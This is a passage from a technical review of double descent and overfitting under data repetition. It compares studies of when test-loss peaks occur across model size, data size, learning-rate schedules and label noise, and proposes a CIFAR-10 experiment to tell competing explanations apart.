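For 800 million parameters, the range runs from about 43 to 1,800 repeats. Making the model ten times larger lowers both edges by a factor of three to four. At 200 billion parameters the lower edge is about two repeats, hence the paper's warning that seeing text just twice might harm the largest models. That extrapolation is to a model more than a hundred times larger than any trained for the paper, and it assumes the same 100 billion tokens. The fits were also noisy, and the trend became clear only after averaging over five levels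 of repetition.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, located the peak itself, again across finished runs. They trained models of six sizes and kept repetition at 10%. The standard run used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computation, and others were between a quarter and four times as long. For each combination of size and length, they varied the repeat count and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the final test losses. The worst repeat count followed

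$$r_{\text{peak}}=2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$$

so it was almost inversely proportional to model size. The table shows their smallest and largest models in standard runs.

| Parameters | Parameters without embeddings | Training tokens | Worst repeat count | Size of the subset at that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 4.9 million | 0.7 billion | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million | 169 million | 6.9 billion | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens |

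Both counts fall within the range that Hernandez and colleagues' formulas give for models of these sizes. The peaks were low and often broad, with a worst loss 1.0% to 4.2% higher than that of a run without repetition. Even so, at its worst repeat count, the largest model did only as well as a run without repetition that used two-thirds as much computation.

Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the law as a summary of their experiments. They used one architecture and one corpus, trained each setting once, and tested the largest model only at the standard length. The law must also fail for large models, because at about 60 billion parameters it predicts a worst repeat count below one, meaning the model would see the "repeated" text less than once.

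Their exponent also depends on how they count parameters. N includes the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which make up 85% of the smallest model but only half of the largest. Without them, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest, not 10 times, and the exponent calculated from just these two models changes from about −0.95 to −0.62, much closer to the exponents from 2022. Hernandez and colleagues probably left out embeddings, because one of their models had only 1.5 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from how they define model size.

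The number of repeats that gave the worst result hardly changed with the length of training. When training ran four times as long, the worst result came from a subset about four times as large, repeated about as often. If the worst run is the one that ends on its own peak, then the peak within a run comes after a fixed number of repeats, at a step proportional to the size of the subset. Diffusion models start to copy faces according to the same rule. For language models, this timing is only an inference, because Chudnovsky and colleagues report just the loss at the end of each run. They also lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, so a short run is not the same as the first part of a long one.

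### Exact copies in a linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak across runs in a model that has no training time at all. In their linear regression, the label depends on many features but the learner sees only m of them. The training set contains n unique examples and d others that each appear r times. Least squares gives the weights directly, and the expected test loss is

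$$\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2\Big[1+\operatorname{tr}\big(B^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)\,B^{-1}\big)\Big],\qquad B=C_u+r\,C_d$$

Here β_out holds the true weights of the hidden features, and the matrices C_u and C_d describe how much the visible features vary in the unique and the repeated examples. The hidden features act like noise, as missing features do in Bodin and Macris's formula. r is squared in the middle term because this noise is identical in all r copies of an example, whereas it would partly cancel out across r different examples.

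A simpler approximation shows where the peak comes from. If n is much larger than m, and m much larger than d, repetition raises the test loss by about

$$\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2\,\frac{(rd)(rm)}{(n+rm)^2}$$

When the total number of repeated rows, rd, is fixed, repetition does the most damage if each repeated example appears r = n/m times. With fewer repeats, each example has too little weight to distort the fit. With more repeats, the learner fits the repeated examples almost exactly, but there are too few of them to do much harm. For n = 9,000 unique examples, m = 100 visible features and 1,000 repeated rows, the worst case is about 11 examples seen 90 times each. A single example seen 1,000 times does less than a third as much damage.

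This confirms that a peak across runs does not require one within a run. It also gives the right direction for model size if m stands for a model's capacity, because doubling m halves the worst repeat count. But the approximation, which Chudnovsky and colleagues did not derive, predicts that doubling the number of unique examples doubles the worst repeat count, whereas the language models' worst repeat count changed little over a sixteenfold range of training lengths. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that the peak in the regression depends only weakly on n. That may be true of their main simulations, which vary the size of the subset at a fixed repeat count, but it does not hold when the repeated share is fixed, as it was for the language models. The regression therefore explains why an intermediate repeat count can be the worst, but it does not explain the fitted law.

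### Repeating the whole corpus

When a model trains on its entire corpus many times, each repetition is one epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that training for up to four epochs works nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. They also report double descent in models with 14, 44 and 83 million parameters, trained on 100 million unique tokens. Final test loss was higher with 200 epochs than with fewer, but lower again with more than 200.

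Muennighoff and colleagues call this epoch-wise double descent, but each point on their plot is a separately trained model. Each run lowered its learning rate on a schedule fitted to its own length, so the 200-epoch model was not a continuation of any shorter run. All three model sizes got worse at 200 epochs, but the peak could still have shifted considerably with model size without showing on the plot, because the marked epoch counts go from 140 to 200 to 910. In much larger models, with 2.8 to 8.7 billion parameters, test loss rose partway through 44-epoch runs, and they report no second descent.

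Later work has mostly measured when test loss is lowest, and larger models usually reach that point sooner. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) tracked test loss during training on parts of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. At a fixed model size, the minimum came after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, depending on the size of the corpus. With the corpus fixed, larger models reached it earlier. Test loss then rose, and the paper reports no second descent. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) found minima at epoch 5.3 for 134 million parameters and epoch 4.7 for 336 million, followed by a steep rise until the runs ended at epoch 32. The difference between those minima is too small to mean much, given one run per model size and a corpus of only 7.4 million tokens.

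Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, compared the final losses of hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. The simplest formula they fitted for a model with N parameters, trained for k epochs on U unique tokens, is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(Uk)^{\beta}}+P\,(k-1)\frac{N}{U}$$

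The first three terms treat repeated text as if it were new. The last is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with every epoch and is larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best number of epochs:

$$k^*=\left(\frac{\beta B}{P}\cdot\frac{U^{1-\beta}}{N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}\propto U^{0.40}\,N^{-0.70}$$

With the fitted values, a 250-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens does best at about 8 epochs. Doubling the model's size lowers this to about 5, while doubling the corpus instead raises it to about 11. More data therefore delays the best stopping point, by a larger factor in steps than in epochs if the batch size is fixed. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) fitted a similar rule to finished runs, in which the best number of epochs is about 4.5(U/N)^0.51. Its three smallest models, with 14 to 59 million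 parameters, showed no clear rise in test loss even at 64 epochs.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about data by examining how much new text would give the same loss as K epochs on a fixed corpus. Repeated text kept more of its value at high epoch counts when the corpus was larger. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that generate text by a diffusion process, also found that more unique text delays overfitting. It mentions double descent in a minority of runs, but apparently as model size varied rather than training time.

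Regularisation can move the minimum as much as a change in the amount of data. When Lovelace and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold, the penalty coefficient P fell by about 70%. With their fitted values for those runs, the best number of epochs in the example above rises from about 8 to about 16. With the original weight decay, the same rise would require a corpus nearly five times as large. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuned the training settings separately for each model size on 200 million tokens. The best number of epochs was 16 for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and 8 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. But the larger models also had stronger weight decay and mostly lower learning rates, so size was not the only difference.

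Lovelace and colleagues note that their formula cannot produce a second descent. Their runs ended after 16 epochs, and most of the other runs ended well before 200 epochs, the point at which Muennighoff's small models performed worst. Test loss might have fallen again in longer runs.

There may also be a real difference between repeating a whole corpus and repeating a subset. Even at 90% repetition, Hernandez's models received 10 billion tokens of new text over the run. Once a model has memorised the subset, its loss there is close to zero and the subset contributes little to each update. The new text then has more influence, which could bring test loss down again. A model that repeats its whole corpus gets no new text after the first epoch. This cannot be the only explanation for recovery if the small models of Muennighoff and colleagues really did recover, but it is easy to test by taking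 an 800-million-parameter run at its peak test loss, replacing the new text with text the model has already seen, and checking whether test loss still falls.

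## Comparing the shifts, and what they can show

In most of the experiments on model size, larger models reached the timed point on the test curve sooner. However, the point timed, the unit of time and the optimiser differ between experiments. The table lists the main cases under the sections that report them.

| Section and study | Point timed | Unit | Optimiser | More data | Larger model | Measured or predicted |
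|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks on mislabelled images: Nakkiran and colleagues | First peak in test error | Epochs | Adam | Later in steps | Earlier | Model size measured, data predicted |
| Linear regression with a fast and a slow feature: Heckel and Yilmaz | First minimum and first peak in test loss | Steps (same as epochs) | Full-batch gradient descent | Minimum later, peak earlier | Peak later with more fast features, earlier with more slow ones | Predicted by their formula |
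| Image classifiers with measured amounts of label noise: *When and how epochwise double descent happens* | None, only whether test error had a peak | Epochs | SGD | Not varied | Clear peak only in the two widest networks | Presence measured, timing not reported |
| What changes inside a network around the peak: Kubo and colleagues | First peak in test loss | Epochs | Adam | Not varied | Peak only in the largest network | Measured, but with one peak there is no shift |
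| Trading model size against training time: Boopathy and Fiete | First time test loss beats a constant guess | Epochs | SGD | No shift reported | Earlier | Measured, but only predicted for the peak |
| Diffusion models trained on faces: Bonnaire and colleagues | Start of the rise in test loss, and first copies | Steps | SGD with momentum | Later in steps, at the same epoch | First copies earlier | Measured |
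| Diffusion models trained on faces: Urfin and colleagues | First minimum and first peak in test loss | Steps | Adam | Number of faces not varied | Minimum hardly moves, peak probably earlier | Minimum measured, peak inferred |
| Language models trained on repeated text: Chudnovsky and colleagues | Worst number of repeats across finished runs | Repeats | Decaying learning rate | Hardly changes in longer runs with larger subsets | Fewer repeats | Measured across runs, inferred within a run |

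None of these studies timed the first peak on two training sets that differed only in size. Those that measured an effect of more data timed something else, such as the start of overfitting. There is more evidence on model size, but some of it is about the first peak and some is about much earlier points. "Earlier" in one row and "later" in another may not conflict, because they can describe different points on the same curve.

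### Steps, schedules and learning rates

At a fixed batch size, an epoch takes more steps when the training set is larger. A landmark therefore moves to a later epoch only if its step number grows by a larger factor than the training set does (see the conversion in "Diffusion models trained on faces").

The number of updates can also determine whether a peak appears. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, trained random-feature models of many sizes on MNIST digits for 1,000 epochs. With 500 training examples and batches of 32, an epoch is 16 steps, and test error peaked where the number of features equalled the number of examples. With batches of 256 or 500, an epoch is two steps or one, and the peak disappeared. Training for ten times as many epochs brought it back. This peak was over model size, but the same problem affects peaks over training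 time. If two runs have the same number of epochs and only one has a peak, the other may have had too few updates.

A learning-rate schedule can shift the peak too. Nakkiran and colleagues tied their SGD schedule to steps so that they could compare training sets of different sizes. At step t, the rate was

$$\gamma(t)=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1+\lfloor t/512\rfloor}}$$

so two runs at the same step had the same rate, however many epochs each had completed. In the intervention experiments of *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, the rate was instead inversely proportional to the epoch number, with a batch size of 16. That was harmless there, because the training set never changed size. But suppose someone used the same rule to compare 50,000 images with 10,000. After 312,500 steps, the larger run would be at epoch 100 and the smaller one at epoch 500, with a fifth of the learning rate.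 The smaller run would need about 100 billion epochs for its learning rates to add up to the total that the larger run reaches in 100. A peak at epoch 100 on the large set might never appear on the small one, whatever causes it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tried a schedule that lowers the learning rate whenever the training loss has stopped improving for a set number of steps. Fitting the training set can then trigger a drop in the learning rate, which could itself start the second descent. Their runs with a constant rate avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the peak moves with the time at which the model fits the training set.

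Extra width can act like a higher learning rate, depending on the parameterisation, as "Trading model size against training time" explains. The scale of the inputs also affects the peak. Liu and Flanigan's peak disappeared when they left the features unnormalised or shrank them, because gradient descent then no longer reached a low enough training loss. Two labs that train the same network on the same images could therefore see peaks at different times if they prepare the images differently.

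### When the minimum and the peak converge

In the regression of Heckel and Yilmaz, more data delays the first minimum but brings the first peak forward. Part of this opposite movement follows from the shape of the curve. If a bump in a smooth curve shrinks until it vanishes, its minimum and peak must end up at the same step, so anything that weakens the peak enough will bring the two together. The opposite movement alone is therefore not clear evidence of fast and slow features.

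Reducing label noise has the same effect without changing the amount of data, as in the linear model of *When and how epochwise double descent happens*. If more data makes a peak both earlier and much lower, the timing may add little information beyond the height. An earlier peak is more informative if it is still large.

### Peaks in loss and peaks in error

Some rows of the table are for test loss and others are for test error, and the two need not peak at the same time. If a network becomes much more confident in its remaining mistakes, test loss can rise even while test error falls.

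Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, give an early example of a double descent in test loss. They wanted to stop networks from becoming overconfident once they had fitted the training set. Their method, called flooding, replaces the training loss J with

$$\tilde J=|J-b|+b$$

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. While the loss is above b, training proceeds as usual. Below b, the gradient changes sign and each step pushes the loss back up, so it hovers around b. The network can still classify every training image correctly, and at the best flood levels it often did.

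When Ishida and colleagues trained with flooding, test loss fell, rose and fell again on most of their image datasets, sometimes within about 100 epochs and without added label noise. They believed they were the first to see epoch-wise double descent in test loss. This may be true for deep networks, but Baldi and Chauvin had analysed similar curves in linear networks in 1991.

Test error behaved differently from test loss. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, trained without flooding, finished with 88.05% accuracy. Early stopping at the epoch with the best validation accuracy gave 88.06%, almost no improvement. Overconfidence can raise test loss considerably without changing accuracy much.

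The timing of a peak under flooding probably depends on the flood level, b. Training loss reaches a higher b sooner, so the second descent should also start sooner, even with the same data, network and learning rate. This is an inference, because Ishida and colleagues did not report peak times, but it shows how a peak can move for a reason that has little to do with an interpolation threshold or slow features.

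### How precisely a peak can be located

The top of a test curve is often flat, so random variation between measurements can move the highest point a long way. In an invented example, test error is half a percentage point below its peak at half the peak time and at twice the peak time. If the curve is a parabola on a logarithmic time axis and the measurements vary randomly by 0.1 percentage points, the highest one could easily come 27% too early or 36% too late. Either error is larger than the 24% shift caused by doubling the data in the worked regression.

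Averaging ten runs would reduce the jitter to about 0.03 points and the likely error to 16% in one direction and 19% in the other, which is still only slightly smaller than the shift. Averaging also flattens the peak if its timing varies between runs. It is safer to smooth each run in the same way, record when its peak occurs, and report the spread across runs.

Such differences between runs are a familiar problem for early stopping. Ishida and colleagues point out that the best epoch in one run may not be a good place to stop in another, because optimisation and batch composition vary randomly. A team also cannot detect a 24% shift if it saves a network only at epochs 50, 100 and 200, because the checkpoints are too far apart.

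### What a shift can establish

A shift that recurs across seeds is a regular pattern within one set-up, and it can be useful even if its cause is unknown. If the first minimum takes 1.7 times as many steps to reach whenever the data doubles, a team can estimate when to stop training on a set twice as large. The team has no reason to expect the same factor with another optimiser or another kind of data.

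A shift can also refute an explanation that predicts the opposite direction under the same conditions. If more data makes a network take longer to fit its training set but the peak comes earlier, an explanation that places the peak at the moment of fitting is wrong for that network. If more data delays a large peak in a linear model with many more examples than features, something is wrong with Heckel and Yilmaz's formula.

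The conditions matter because both accounts come in several versions. Diffusion models trained on more data take longer to learn details specific to the training set, so they start overfitting later. If classifiers behave similarly, their first peak could also come later with more data, even if slow features cause the second descent. A later peak would then be evidence against the regression formula but not against the general idea of fast and slow features.

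A shift in the predicted direction is weaker evidence, because rival explanations often predict it too. For example, an earlier peak in wider networks could result from greater effective model complexity, a higher effective learning rate, or slow features becoming easier to learn.

An explanation fitted to a curve afterwards can match it well and still predict nothing new. Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar illustrate this with a deliberately absurd theory in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They rounded a network's parameters, counted the prime numbers among them, and showed that this count tracked test performance through a double descent. They recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions before running the experiment. The timing of the peak is well suited to this, because researchers can use each account to predict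 the direction and rough size of a shift.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

Boopathy and Fiete proposed three tests of whether peaks over model size come from the interpolation threshold or from noise that networks learn early. None of these tests measures when an epoch-wise peak occurs. A direct test would vary data size and width together, and separately record when each network fits its training set and when its test curve peaks.

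One version would train ResNet18s of width 64 and 128 on 25,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The smaller set should be a random half of each class in the larger one. Both sets should have 20% wrong labels, and each image should keep the same label throughout. Every run would use SGD with a constant learning rate and a batch size of 128, without data augmentation. Both widths should use maximal-update parameterisation, so that extra width does not simply speed up training.

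An epoch would be 196 steps on the 25,000-image set and 391 on the 50,000-image set. If every run lasted 1,564,000 steps, that would be nearly 8,000 epochs on the smaller set and 4,000 on the larger one. Measuring each network every time the step count grew by 5%, starting at step 100, would take about 200 measurements. Each measurement should include test loss, test error and training error, with the time in both steps and epochs.

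The point at which a network has fitted its training data needs more than one definition. With 20% wrong labels, a network that has fitted all the correct ones has a training error of 10% when it has memorised half of the wrong labels, 5% at three-quarters, and 1% at 95%. Recording when it reaches each of these error levels would show whether the result depends on which one is used to define fitting.

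The intervention would change how fast the layers learn relative to each other. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the peak in a ResNet18 by reducing the step size in the later half of its layers, but this may also have changed when the network fitted its training set. The new experiment should therefore raise the step size in the earlier layers until the network reaches 10% training error at the same step as it does without the intervention. This may take trial and error, and may not be possible at every strength of the intervention.

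The table gives the predictions relative to the width-64 network trained on 25,000 images. The last column assumes, as in the regression, that more data reduces the noise to be fitted but does not slow the learning of any feature.

| Training images | Width | If the peak comes from effective model complexity | If it comes from fast and slow features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 64 | Peak close to the moment of fitting | Peak may be far from the moment of fitting |
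| 50,000 | 64 | Peak later in steps, by about the same factor as fitting | Peak earlier in steps, at less than half the epoch number, and lower |
| 25,000 | 128 | Peak earlier if the wider network fits sooner | Little change, unless width alters the relative speeds of the features |
| 50,000 | 128 | Peak moves with fitting, perhaps hardly at all if the two effects cancel | Peak earlier and lower than in the reference, unless width alters the relative speeds |
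| 25,000, intervention | 64 | Peak at the same step as before | Peak shrinks or disappears |
| 50,000, intervention | 64 | Peak at the same step as before | Peak shrinks, and disappears more easily than with 25,000 images |
| 25,000, intervention | 128 | Peak at the same step as before | Peak shrinks or disappears |
| 50,000, intervention | 128 | Peak at the same step as before | Peak shrinks, and disappears more easily than with 25,000 images |

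With ten seeds for each of the eight cells, this would take 80 long runs. A few pilot runs should come first, to check that the peak is still large with 50,000 images. If the peak has nearly vanished, it will be close to the minimum for the geometric reason above, and the comparison between data sizes will mean little.

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, where the accounts predict shifts in opposite directions. An earlier peak with later fitting would be very hard to reconcile with the complexity account. A later peak would be less decisive, because more data might also slow the memorisation of wrong labels. The intervention would help in that case, because it changes the speed of learning but not the data or the moment of fitting.

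The effective model complexity hypothesis allows a peak near the threshold but doesn't require one, so it would still be consistent with the results if the peak disappeared under the intervention. If the peak instead stayed at the same step and height, that would be evidence against the account based on layer speeds.

Both causes may also operate together. For instance, the peak might move with fitting when the width changes but shrink under the intervention. A single measured shift in epochs could not show that both causes were present.

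### Does it matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent rarely matters to people who build models. They note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale, and that ordinary regularisation, including early stopping, usually removes it. They still consider it a useful test case for broad theories, such as theories of generalisation. Chou and colleagues also write that clean, extreme forms of double descent typically do not arise in real-world training.

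Liu and Flanigan reach a similar conclusion. To recover a missing peak, they usually had to keep training for 200 to 400 times as long as the models had taken to reach zero training error, which few people would do with a large network.

Most of this evidence concerns peaks over model size. Large language models that train on most of their text only once are unlikely to have an epoch-wise peak, so their smooth scaling curves provide little evidence about models trained on small datasets for hundreds of epochs. Early stopping does not always remove the peak over model size. Nakkiran and colleagues found that ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise still had one when each network stopped at its best epoch.

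Longer training seems to have improved results in time-series forecasting. In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023) retrained three published Transformer models on nine public datasets, including electricity use, exchange rates and illness. The original models had trained for at most 10 epochs and stopped if validation loss did not improve for three. The new runs lasted up to 1,000 epochs, in most cases without stopping early, and gave the best result on 50 of 72 benchmarks.

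Some validation curves showed a clear second descent. One Autoformer model's loss on exchange rates rose from below 1 to above 2 by about epoch 100, then fell below its earlier minimum. Other curves kept falling from the start, which suggests that those models had not trained long enough. In at least one case, the loss was still rising at epoch 1,000.

The total of 50 makes the benefit look more uniform than it was. The 72 benchmarks are 36 forecasting tasks, each scored by both squared and absolute error, and only one of the three retrained models has to do well to set a new best result. Longer training lowered FEDformer's squared error on 23 of the 36 tasks, Autoformer's on 19 and Informer's on 17. FEDformer's largest gains were on the illness data, where its squared error fell by 10% to 19%. Autoformer improved on two of the four exchange-rate tasks and got worse on the other two, and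 its error more than doubled on one of them.

Assandri and colleagues also changed the learning rate schedule, from exponential decay to a constant rate after epoch 5. Long runs would otherwise have achieved very little. If the rate halves every epoch, for example, all the epochs after the fifth add up to at most one more epoch at the fifth epoch's rate. But the new models differed from the old ones in both schedule and training length. Training for 10 epochs with the new schedule would show how much of the gain came from each.

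The study is therefore good evidence that training stopped too soon for some published forecasting models, but weaker evidence that a second descent is usually worth waiting for. For a small model trained many times on the same data, it is sensible to let one run continue well past the first rise in validation loss and keep the best checkpoint. If no second descent appears, only the extra computation is wasted, though for a very large model that may be too much to justify the check.
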